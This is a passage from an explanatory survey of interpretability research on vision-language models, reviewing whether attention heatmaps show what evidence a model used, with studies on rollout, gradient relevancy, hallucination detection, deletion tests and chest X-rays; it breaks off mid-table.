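In Abnar and Zuidema's small text model, rollout matched the effect of blanking out words more closely than raw weights did. But rollout treats every weight as a share of information, so it ignores the value vectors. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that it favours early tokens in models where each position can attend only to earlier ones. LLaVA places the image before the question, so uncorrected rollout would probably overstate the image's contribution.

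Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, criticise rollout for adding up contributions that should cancel. Their own method, gradient-weighted relevancy, starts from a particular output:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the logit of "green".
2. For every attention weight, compute the gradient, which tells how fast that logit would rise if the weight rose.
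3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over heads. The result for one layer is a matrix Ā.
4. Start with an identity matrix *R*, in which each token is relevant only to itself, and update it at every layer:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

5. Read off the row for the position that produces the answer.

For example, one head might have a weight of 0.3 on the lamp with a gradient of 2, and another a weight of 0.9 with a gradient of −1. The products are 0.6 and −0.9. The negative product becomes zero, so the average is 0.3, while the raw weights average 0.6. Choosing "red" in step 1 would give a different map, whereas raw attention and rollout give the same map regardless of the choice. The gradient also passes through all later layers, so it will be small if those layers cancel the head's contribution.

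The method also has limitations. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a weight, so it may not predict the effect of removing a whole patch. Setting negative products to zero hides regions that count against the answer. If a researcher applies either method only to the language model, the map stops at the visual tokens and doesn't show how the encoder mixed information between patches.

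In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether the part of the input with the largest explanation weight supports the model's answer at all. They removed that part and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. If the weight was positive and confidence rose, the explanation failed the test. They averaged the results over three ways of removing the part, since any one of them could disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

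On VQA 2.0, a large set of questions about photographs, raw attention failed the test 40% of the time. The rate would have been 50% if the highlighted regions were as likely to lower confidence as to raise it. Raw weights are never negative, so they cannot mark a region as counting against the answer. Multiplying attention by its gradient reduced failures to 6%, and using only the gradient's sign reduced them to 27%. The test is not demanding, because it examines only one part of each input and only the direction of that part's effect. On two text datasets, failures became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers, which is a reason for caution with today's much deeper models.

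### Heads that do more than one thing

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that researchers at Anthropic used to study what individual heads do in a large text model, Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool displays a head's behaviour over a broad collection of texts. It also breaks each attention score down into pairs of features, which are recognisable patterns in the hidden states such as "this token ends a line".

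An earlier study of how the model tracks the width of a line of text had identified one attention head. On broad data, this head also links the pieces of long words that the model splits up, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two pieces of years such as 1776. When the team varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed that limit.

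Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly contained such a question. It seems to more generally repeat relevant content from earlier in the text, though Luger and colleagues aren't fully convinced that this is a single behaviour.

A third head attends to places that don't belong with the others. The team wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The pattern was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from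 the name of a Zambian charity. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A heatmap over the words would have shown the strong link to "a" but not the information copied there.

Luger and colleagues are optimistic about interpreting attention, but they describe several obstacles. An attention head can perform unrelated functions, and they suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, although nobody has confirmed an example in a real language model. Even a head with a single function may compute something too complex to describe briefly. These results come from text, but they suggest that anyone who selects heads in a vision-language model because they highlight the right object in "where is the dog?" questions should also check what those heads do with documents, charts and pictures without a dog. The tool makes this easier on open models,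 and Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, offer it for more than 36,000 heads in 37 such models.

### Four claims about a bright region

People draw quite different conclusions from the same heatmap. If a model answers "green" and the map is bright over the traffic light, a reader may take it to support any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it could be false despite the bright map |
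|---|---|---|
| The model read this region | The tokens there carry information about the lamp, and reading them changes the hidden state | The value vectors are close to zero |
| The region was necessary | Hiding the lamp changes the answer or lowers its probability | A second green light is visible |
| The region was sufficient | The answer survives when everything else is hidden | Without the pole and street, the model doesn't recognise a traffic light |
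| The model understood the region | The answer stays correct when the lamp, the scene and the wording change | The model goes by the position of the lit lamp and fails on a horizontal signal |

An attention weight is most direct as evidence of whether the model took information from a region of the input, because the head multiplies attention weights by value vectors to compute its output. Even for this claim, a researcher has to check the value vectors and find out what the region's tokens contain.

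Whether part of an image is necessary for a model's answer is a separate question from whether it is sufficient, and testing either requires changing the image or the computation. Suppose an image shows two green lights. If the question is "Are both lights green?", each light is necessary and neither is sufficient. If the answer depends only on there being a green light, either may be sufficient, and neither is necessary. This redundancy may also partly explain why Serrano and Smith could so often remove the most attended sentence without changing the result.

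To say that a model understands is to make a claim about how it behaves across many pictures and questions. How many variations it has to handle is partly a matter of judgement, but even an accurate attention map for one answer about one picture cannot settle whether the model understands.

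## Observational studies of attention and correct answers

A single heatmap is weak evidence, but researchers can record attention for thousands of questions and look for patterns, without altering the image or the model. Some studies compare attention with boxes that people drew around the evidence for each answer, and others with whether the model answered correctly. Attention tends to fall on the relevant part of the image but poorly predicts whether the answer will be correct.

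### Attention on the evidence behind wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Seeing but Not Believing* whether models answer incorrectly because they fail to find the evidence or because they fail to use it. They first measured how much attention the image and the text receive. An image often has many more tokens than the question, so total attention can be misleading. They therefore calculated the average attention per token for the image and for the text, and divided each by the average over the whole input.

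For example, an input might have 576 visual tokens and 24 text tokens. If the image receives 48% of the total attention, each visual token gets half the input's average and each text token gets 13 times the average. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, text tokens received more attention than visual tokens throughout, but the balance shifted towards the image in deeper layers. The first layer spread its image attention almost evenly, layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention, and layers 16 to about 26 concentrated on small regions.

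To check whether these were the right regions, the team used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people marked the part of each image that supports the answer. In the deeper layers of every model family they examined, visual tokens inside the marked boxes received much more attention than those outside. This was also true when the model answered wrongly, a pattern the team calls "seeing but not believing".

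How well attention picks out the box depends a lot on the layer. The team used AUROC to measure how well each layer's attention ranks patches inside the box above those outside it. On 100 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 0.84 over all 32 layers and 0.92 over its best four (14, 15, 17 and 19). Gemma-3-4B averaged 0.65 over all layers and 0.80 over its best four.

"Seeing" may be too strong a word for attention to the relevant part of an image. The four datasets in the main experiments consist largely of questions about text on signs, receipts, documents and infographics. If a model attends to the line with the total on a receipt, it has located the line, but the visual tokens there may not contain legible digits.

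### Highlighting what the model attends to

Liu and colleagues then used the attention maps to help the models answer. Their method, Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), darkens the parts of the image that receive little attention:

1. On about 100 questions with marked evidence, find the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the boxes.
2. For a new question, average the attention of those layers on each patch.
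3. Smooth out isolated spikes, which are patches that score more than ten times as high as any neighbour, and blur the map.
4. Darken the image according to the map and ask the question again.

With the team's settings, a pixel with a map value *e* between 0 and 1 keeps a fraction 0.5 + 0.5*e* of its brightness. The most attended areas keep all of their brightness, areas with a value of 0.2 keep 60%, and ignored areas keep half.

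The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Original image | With VEA | Whose attention made the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | Its own |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | Its own |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | Its own |
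| Gemma-3-27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | Its own |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

Accuracy rose for all eight models, by 5.7 points on average. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models used too much memory, so the team gave them images highlighted using attention from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The largest gain, 11 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore does not show whether that model had found the evidence itself. The four models that used their own attention gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

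Part of those gains may come from the prompt. With VEA, the team also told the models to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region, which could by itself raise the number of exact matches. The team also tested an instruction to focus on the evidence, without any highlighting, and it changed accuracy by less than one point, but it did not include the rule about using only words from the picture. Better evidence for the highlighting is that exact matches fell from 73.4% to 68.3% when the team left out the blurring. They fell to 71.0% when the team skipped the selection of layers, so the quality of the map seems to matter.

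Even if the highlighting caused the entire gain, that wouldn't prove that the model had the evidence and failed to use it. VEA darkens the background, which changes the input to the image encoder, so the encoder may produce clearer visual tokens for the region that stays bright. VEA could therefore improve the model's perception of the evidence as well as its use of it.

### Attention to the right image among several

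A model can also answer correctly after attending to the wrong thing. *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this an implicit visual misunderstanding. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly answers a question about the first of several images, but its explanation describes the second.

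To measure how often this happens, they built a benchmark of questions with 2 to 20 images each, only one of which contains the answer. It has 537 easy questions, such as matching a caption to a picture, and 528 hard ones about documents, textbooks, street scenes and other material. They removed hard questions that a model could answer without the images, kept those that GPT-4o answered correctly from a single image, and checked the rest by hand.

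At each layer they compute the average attention that image *i* receives from the question and from the model's answer:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{H\,m\,n_i}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} a^{(h)}_{jk}$$

Here *H* is the number of heads, *m* the number of text positions and *n*ᵢ the number of tokens in the image. Dividing by *n*ᵢ prevents a large image from getting a higher value just because it has more tokens. The image with the highest value over the last few layers is the one the model focuses on. Attention accuracy is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model focuses on the image that contains the answer. If a model answers 80 questions correctly and focuses on the right image for 60 of them, its attention accuracy is 75%.

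On the hard questions, the measure revealed differences that answer accuracy did not. In the table, the last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Correct answers | Attention accuracy | Correct answers with the focus on another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.7% | 95.2% | 4% of all questions |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78.2% | 91.8% | 6% of all questions |
| InternVL2-8B | 74.6% | 72.8% | 20% of all questions |

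LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2 differed by less than four points in answer accuracy, but InternVL2 focused on another image while answering correctly about three times as often as LLaVA-OneVision did. When the team shuffled the order of the images, attention accuracy varied by less than one point on average, while answer accuracy varied by four to five points.

It is less clear that a focus on another image means the model misunderstood. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning that Qwen2-VL-7B wrote for its correct answers. GPT-4o found no errors, which is consistent with the model's attention accuracy of 100% on the easy questions. But because the check found no misunderstandings, it can't show that the measure would detect one. The reported scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team tried three ways of combining layers, varied the number of layers, and kept the best result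 for each model.

Another problem is that the measure includes attention from the answer's own words. Once a model has written "the fourth image shows", the words that follow may attend to the fourth image because the answer has just mentioned it. The answer itself could therefore cause some of the agreement between attention and answer.

In an appendix, the team computed the same share for wrong answers on four of the six hard tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B focused on the right image in 88.5% of its wrong answers, and InternVL2-8B in 81.8%. The InternVL2-8B figure is higher than its 72.8% for correct answers, though the two come from different sets of tasks. Attention accuracy can help compare models, but a model's focus on the right image is little reason to trust a particular answer.

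### Does focused attention predict a correct answer?

Many people would trust an answer more if the attention map shows one bright, compact spot than if it shows faint patches everywhere. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan et al., 2026) tested this intuition on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia et al., 2026), reports mostly the same experiments, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

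The team averaged the attention on each patch over heads and answer tokens, rescaled the result to add up to 1, and computed two numbers from it. Spatial entropy measures how spread out the attention is:

$$H_s = -\sum_{s} m_s \log m_s$$

Here *m*ₛ is the share of attention on patch *s*. With four patches, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.94, and four equal shares give 1.39. If all the attention is on one patch, the entropy is 0.

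The component count measures how fragmented the attention is. The team kept only the most attended patches, which together hold 30% of the attention, and counted the separate regions they form. They subtracted one from this count, so a single region scores 0.

On 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the component count (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for spatial entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). These intervals rule out all but very weak linear relationships in this pool of questions.

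But the pool combines 1,000 questions from the hardest split of POPE, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 questions on counting and spatial relations. The best attention pattern probably depends on the task. Attention should be on one spot for "Is there a chair?" and on several for "How many players are there?", so opposite relationships between attention and correctness could cancel out. Mann and colleagues found that attention was compact and on the relevant object in about 15% of the LLaVA errors they examined. It was scattered in about 22% of the correct answers, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

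Pooling can't fully explain this result, because the two measures did no better on POPE alone, with AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.505. Averaging over heads could also have hidden a few informative ones, but attention features from the heads that contributed most to the output still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness.

A more flexible method did predict correctness. The team trained a small neural network on the full attention maps of all 32 LLaVA layers (18,432 numbers per question), and it reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. Attention therefore carries some information about correctness, but not in a form a person could read from a heatmap.

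The models are also fairly old and small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Mann and colleagues point out that attention might be more closely tied to correctness in larger models.

### Better predictors from the same models

The same project compared attention with several other signals. The table shows how well each predicted correct answers on POPE, as an AUROC.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
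|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial entropy and component count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Margin of the correct answer at an intermediate layer | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The margin is the logit-lens score of the correct token minus that of the best wrong one. Computing it requires the answer key, so it is useful for tracing where an answer forms but not for flagging errors in practice. In LLaVA, the margins of right and wrong answers began to diverge around layer 21. At the layer where they were furthest apart, the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each position separately, accounted for 82% of the growth. For PaliGemma the figure was 48%. An attention map doesn't show what these parts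 do, which may be one reason it is such a weak indicator of correctness.

The team trained the probe to predict from a hidden state whether the answer would be correct. It was by far the best signal on POPE for two of the three models. But it was trained on other POPE questions, so it may partly rely on patterns specific to that benchmark. If a model's errors were mostly false "yes" answers, for instance, a probe could do fairly well just by detecting a "yes". On two broader benchmarks, VQAv2 and TextVQA, the probes scored between 0.72 and 0.85, and in three of the six comparisons the answer's probability predicted correctness better than the probe did.

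The results on the 90 open-ended questions need more caution. For each of the three models, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* lists the same AUROC on these questions as on POPE, which would be an unlikely coincidence. For PaliGemma it lists 0.738, while *Where Reliability Lives* gives 0.834.

Agreement among sampled answers is also known as self-consistency. The team asked each question ten times with some randomness in the choice of words and recorded the share of the most common answer. If eight answers are "yes" and two are "no", self-consistency is 0.8. Its correlation with correctness was 0.43, and when all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. Measuring self-consistency doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

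Self-consistency did oddly better on POPE than the probability of the answer, and by a wide margin. If the model answers with a single "yes" or "no", ten samples give only a rough estimate of that same probability, so they should add little information. The recorded probability may have belonged to a different token from the one that decided the answer. The low figures are therefore not a good reason to dismiss answer probability.

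In one of a few interventions, Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, so the models do use information in these patches. To show that these patches matter more than others, the drop would have to be larger than the drop from hiding the same number of random patches.

The team then switched off individual units in the hidden state. In LLaVA, switching off the five units that the probe relied on most lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, while switching off five random units had no effect. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, accuracy barely fell even when the team switched off about half the units in an important layer. The team concludes that LLaVA concentrates the relevant information in a few units and that the other two models spread it widely. The evidence about LLaVA is thin, since the drop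 is a net loss of four correct answers out of 200.

### Attention can be in the right place and still not predict correctness

Liu and colleagues found more attention on the evidence than on other regions of the same image. Mann and colleagues compared attention across questions and found that it was no more focused for right answers than for wrong ones. Both findings can be true, partly because attention can be sharply focused on the wrong object. Even measuring whether attention is on the evidence might not predict correctness.

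Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and for each one a researcher records whether its attention is mainly on the evidence. The counts are invented:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention mainly on the evidence** | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| **Attention mainly elsewhere** | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The model is right 70% of the time whether or not its attention is on the evidence, so knowing where its attention was doesn't help predict whether an answer is right. Its attention is on the evidence for 80% of the questions, which is impressive if the evidence covers only a small part of each image. Because the figure is also 80% for the wrong answers, a researcher could truthfully report that the model usually finds the evidence even when it answers incorrectly.

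A small difference also wouldn't do much to help a user decide whether to trust an answer. If attention were on the evidence for 85% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, the AUROC would be only 0.55, though with thousands of questions the difference would easily be statistically significant.

In one of Mann and colleagues' examples, PaliGemma received a picture of a dog on a surfboard and was asked whether the dog was wearing a collar. Its attention was more concentrated than for 85% of the questions and formed a single region on the dog. The dog had a red collar, but the model answered "No". To answer well, the model had to recognise the collar as well as attend to the dog. The probability of "No" was only 0.546, so here it was a better warning than the heatmap.

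### Detecting invented objects from attention to earlier words

Attention seems to work much better for detecting hallucinated objects in image descriptions. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida, examines how much attention goes to the words the model has already written. A model that has just described a table, a plate and a knife may add a fork because forks often appear with these objects. The team hypothesizes that in such cases the model relies on its own text instead of the image.

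Their Prelim Attention Score (PAS) adds up the attention on all earlier words of the description and averages the result over the *H* heads of the first layer:

$$\mathrm{PAS}_k = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{earlier words}} a^{(h)}_{kj}$$

Here *k* is the position of the object word. If the model's attention at "fork" is 50% on the marker at the start of the input, 10% on the image, 10% on the user's instruction and 30% on the description so far, the score is 0.3. A higher score means the model is more likely to have invented the object. Computing the score requires no training and no extra run of the model.

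The team asked three 7-billion-parameter models to describe about 10,800 photographs from two datasets that list the objects in each picture. An object word counted as a hallucination if the object wasn't on the list. Across models and datasets, PAS separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. An earlier method based on attention to the image averaged 0.80. The team also compared the model's output for the actual image with its average output for many other images. The best version of that test averaged 0.82 and required running the model an extra time for every comparison image.

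These results are compatible with the near-zero correlations reported by Mann and colleagues. PAS measures how much attention goes to earlier text, not the shape of the attention on the image, and it judges single words in long descriptions rather than answers to questions. A short answer may have almost no earlier text to attend to. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues did not test question answering, and they say the score might behave differently there. The laboratory's announcement, *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), suggests that PAS could eventually support reliability checks in medical imaging and engineering diagrams, but the published tests cover only descriptions of everyday photographs.

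The paper already contained a hint that the explanation might be different. In the first layer, attention to the user's instruction detected hallucinations almost as well as PAS, with the same average AUROC of about 0.85. Even attention to the marker at the start of the input, which contains no information about the picture, reached 0.84. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the attention shares add up to 1, so when one rises the others tend to fall, but something else must still be causing the shares to change.

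### How much of the signal is word position

Models tend to invent objects late in a description, after they have mentioned the obvious ones. The total attention to earlier words also grows as the description gets longer, because there are more of them. If each earlier word receives 0.4% of the attention, ten words receive 4% and eighty receive 32%. A detector that uses this total to find invented objects could therefore work just by recognising words that come late in the description.

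Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested this by using a word's position as a detector, ignoring both the image and the word itself. Across six models, position averaged an AUROC of 0.797, or 0.805 when divided by the length of the description, compared with 0.812 for PAS.

They then deleted all the sentences before an object word and recomputed its score. PAS fell sharply, as it would if it depended on position. But the deletion also removed information, so in a second test they replaced the sentences with text that contained no information about the image. The word stayed at roughly the same position, and its score hardly changed. They estimate that position accounts for about 98% of the fall in PAS and 93% of the fall in a similar score based on attention to the image. In a setting where hallucinations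 occurred earlier in the text, detectors that depended on position did little better than chance.

The same problem affects the common claim that models attend less to the image when they invent an object. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) studied descriptions of 5,000 photographs by LLaVA-1.5-7B. On average, the model attended more to the image when it named real objects than when it named invented ones. But at most positions in the text, it attended to the image at least as much for invented objects as for real ones.

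This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or flips within each group. Suppose the image receives 30% of the attention at early words if the object is real and 32% if it is invented, and 10% and 12% at late words. If 80% of real objects come early and 80% of invented ones come late, attention to the image averages 26% for real objects and 16% for invented ones, even though it is higher for invented objects among both early and late words.

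Repetition has a similar effect. The first mention of an object receives more image attention than later ones, and models repeat real objects more often. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and invented objects largely disappeared. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, likewise found that real and invented objects received equally strong image attention in the middle and late layers. However, the attended regions differed in content. Using the logit lens, the team could read the object's name from them only when the object was real.

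The shape of attention may still be useful in image descriptions. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues report in *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) that attention is sharply peaked for words that name real objects, while words for invented objects tend to have weak links to many scattered parts of the image. Mann and colleagues, by contrast, found that spatial entropy was uninformative about answers to questions. Since position can distort such comparisons, the most convincing test would compare real and invented objects at the same point in the text.

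Zohrabi and colleagues built a detector that makes this kind of comparison. They trained one classifier on attention from individual heads and other internal signals, using data in which real and invented objects were equally common at each position and number of repetitions. It therefore could not succeed by learning position alone. A second classifier estimates how likely an object is to be real from position and repetition only. If the first gives a probability *f* and the second *g*, the combined probability is

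$$p = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

An object mentioned early might have *g* = 0.9. If the internal signals slightly favour its being real, with *f* = 0.6, the combined probability would be 0.93. For an object mentioned late, with *g* = 0.5 and the same internal signals, it would be 0.6. Comparing each combined probability with *g* shows how much the internal signals add.

For simple attention scores, whether total attention to the image is a better detector than position seems to vary by model. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, total attention was slightly worse than position on LLaVA-1.5-7B (AUROC 0.811 against 0.834) but better on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B (0.793 against 0.739).

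## Experiments that hide the image regions a model attends to

An attention map can highlight the right object even if the object had no effect on the answer. To find out whether a highlighted region matters, researchers hide it and ask the question again. Regions chosen by raw attention often do poorly on this test, sometimes no better than regions picked at random. Some maps that combine attention with other information do much better, and so does attention in modules trained to find the evidence.

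### The deletion test

The test starts from questions that the model answers correctly:

1. Compute the heatmap and select its highest-scoring part, such as the top 10% of the image.
2. Cover that part with grey and ask the question again.
3. Restore the image, cover a random region of the same size and ask once more.
4. Compare how often each kind of covering changes the answer.

Suppose that covering the highlighted region changes 60 of 200 answers (30%) and covering a random region changes 20 (10%). The heatmap then finds regions that matter more than average. If both rates were 30%, the heatmap would be useless for finding such regions, even though covering its region changed many answers. This is why the drops in accuracy that Mann and colleagues measured are hard to interpret.

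A more detailed version removes patches one at a time, from highest-scoring to lowest, and tracks the probability of the original answer. With a good map, the probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.3 after a third of the patches and to 0.1 after two thirds, and stay there. With a poor map, it might be 0.8 and 0.6 at those same points and reach 0.1 only when every patch is gone. The areas under these two curves are 0.30 and 0.63, and a lower area is better. The insertion test instead starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring patches first, so a good map makes the probability rise early and gives a high area.

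### Two identical stop signs

A region can influence an answer without being necessary for it. Imagine a photograph with two identical stop signs and the question "Is there a stop sign?" The probabilities are invented:

| What the model can see | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.98 |
| Everything except the left sign | 0.97 |
| Everything except the right sign | 0.97 |
| Everything except the two signs | 0.05 |
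| Only the left sign | 0.95 |
| Only the right sign | 0.95 |

Suppose an image contains two signs, and either one is enough for the model to answer "yes." If the model attends only to the left sign, hiding that sign changes almost nothing, because the right sign is still visible. The attention heatmap then fails the deletion test even if the model did get its "yes" from the left sign. An occlusion map, which hides one small part of the image at a time and records the effect, would be nearly blank. Hiding both signs together would reveal that they matter, and so would showing each one alone. A failed deletion test can therefore mean that the model didn't use the region, or that something else in the image could replace it.

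### Attention on chest X-rays

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tests whether a heatmap over an X-ray shows what a model's diagnosis is based on, as doctors may assume. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked models whether a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart, was present. They mainly tested Google's MedGemma-4B, in its original form and in two versions fine-tuned to answer reworded questions more consistently. They also tested the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-RAD, a model for chest X-rays.

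They first compared attention with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the findings on 637 X-rays. They averaged the attention from the last text token over heads and over layers 10 to 20, kept the 10% of visual tokens that received the most attention, and scored how well these covered each box. For the original MedGemma, the radiologists' boxes scored 0.037, lower than boxes shifted to one side (0.042), boxes of random size (0.048), and boxes placed far away (0.052). The uncertainty range for the radiologists' boxes (0.031 to 0.044) includes the score for shifted boxes, so MedGemma's attention may not avoid the findings, but nothing suggests that it favours them. The pattern was the same in both fine-tuned versions and across nine groups of layers.

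On another 643 X-rays, radiologists had outlined the findings more precisely. No heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total intensity inside the outlines.

In the last test, Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into 256 patches, covered one patch at a time and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then used a rank correlation to compare the resulting occlusion map with the attention map. This test did not depend on where radiologists thought the evidence was. For Qwen3-VL, they used a coarser grid of 64 patches to save memory.

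| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion effect | Attention inside the radiologist's box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The first four correlations are reliably below zero but small, so attention is nearly unrelated to the patches that matter, rather than consistently in the wrong place. MedGemma's answers depended on the marked findings more than its attention suggests, while Qwen3-VL's depended on them less. Two other maps built from attention did no better. When Sadanandan and Behzadan counted changes in either direction, the correlations for MedGemma were −0.20 to −0.26 for raw attention, −0.18 to −0.26 for attention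 rollout, and −0.19 to −0.26 for attention multiplied by its gradient.

LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is misleading. The model gives the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so covering a patch has almost no effect. A rank correlation uses only the order of the effects, so effects of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 give the same result as effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Attention can therefore correlate with effects that are too small to matter.

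### How strong the X-ray evidence is

Because a test that every model fails may itself be faulty, Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary image classifiers trained on chest X-rays as a check. On every measure, the classifiers' heatmaps matched the radiologists' outlines better than they matched shuffled outlines. One of the two, DenseNet121, also passed an insertion test, with an area under the curve of 0.690 against 0.666 for a random order.

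The contrast is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. DenseNet121 had 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outlines, and the best fine-tuned MedGemma had 21.4% of its raw attention there. On the insertion test, DenseNet121's advantage of 0.024 was statistically clear but no larger than the biggest difference among the vision-language models. The best evidence against the attention maps is the comparison with occlusion, which didn't include the classifiers.

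Covering one patch at a time also has the stop-sign problem. An enlarged heart extends over many patches, so a model could rely on it heavily even if its output barely changes when one patch is covered. The weak correlation may therefore be partly due to the occlusion map rather than to attention.

The result was weaker on a second dataset, VinDr-CXR. On 300 questions, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were between +0.05 and +0.06. Attention was still a poor guide to the important patches, but the correlations were no longer negative.

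Another model, CheXagent, doesn't expose its attention to the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the radiologist's whole box and compared the effect with hiding a random box of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the radiologist's box changed the model's preference for its answer by 0.568 more than hiding the random box did. On the first dataset, the difference was 0.038 and could have been due to chance. The model's dependence on the right region therefore seems to vary between sets of X-rays.

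Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, dealt with this by keeping only questions for which editing the expert-marked region of the X-ray changed the model's prediction. In these cases, a heatmap that misses the region has missed something the model used. The 11 explanation methods they tested on six open models often missed the region. Their own method, which locates anatomical regions and measures the effect of altering each one, did considerably better.

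### Showing the model one strip at a time

Occlusion needs a separate run for every patch and overlooks evidence that has a duplicate. *AnswerMap* (2026) describes an alternative from researchers at KAUST in Saudi Arabia and Edge Hill University in England. They cut the image into horizontal and vertical strips, show the model each strip alone, and ask whether the thing in question is present. For each strip they compute the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The score of a cell is the product of the probabilities for its row and its column:

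$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

With two rows at 0.9 and 0.1 and two columns at 0.8 and 0.2, the map is:

| | Left column (0.8) | Right column (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Top row (0.9)** | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| **Bottom row (0.1)** | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The object is most likely at the top left. An eight-by-eight map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion. The method also tests whether a region is sufficient for the model's answer instead of whether it is necessary, so a second stop sign wouldn't make the first one disappear from the map.

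However, the method can give high scores to empty cells when an image contains two objects. If one stop sign is at the top left and the other at the bottom right, both rows and both columns might score 0.9. All four cells where they cross then get 0.81, including two that contain no sign. The scores show which rows and columns contain a sign, but not which row goes with which column. Two signs side by side in the same row don't cause this problem.

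The team tested the maps in two ways. For the agreement test, they asked the model to point to a described object by giving its coordinates, and checked how highly the map ranked the cell containing that point. For the deletion test, they covered the eight highest-scoring of 64 cells. They used TextVQA, which has questions about text in photographs, and GQA, which asks about objects and how they relate to each other. The results are for Qwen3-VL-4B:

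| Map | Agreement with the model's pointing (AUROC) | Answers changed by deletion, TextVQA | Answers changed by deletion, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
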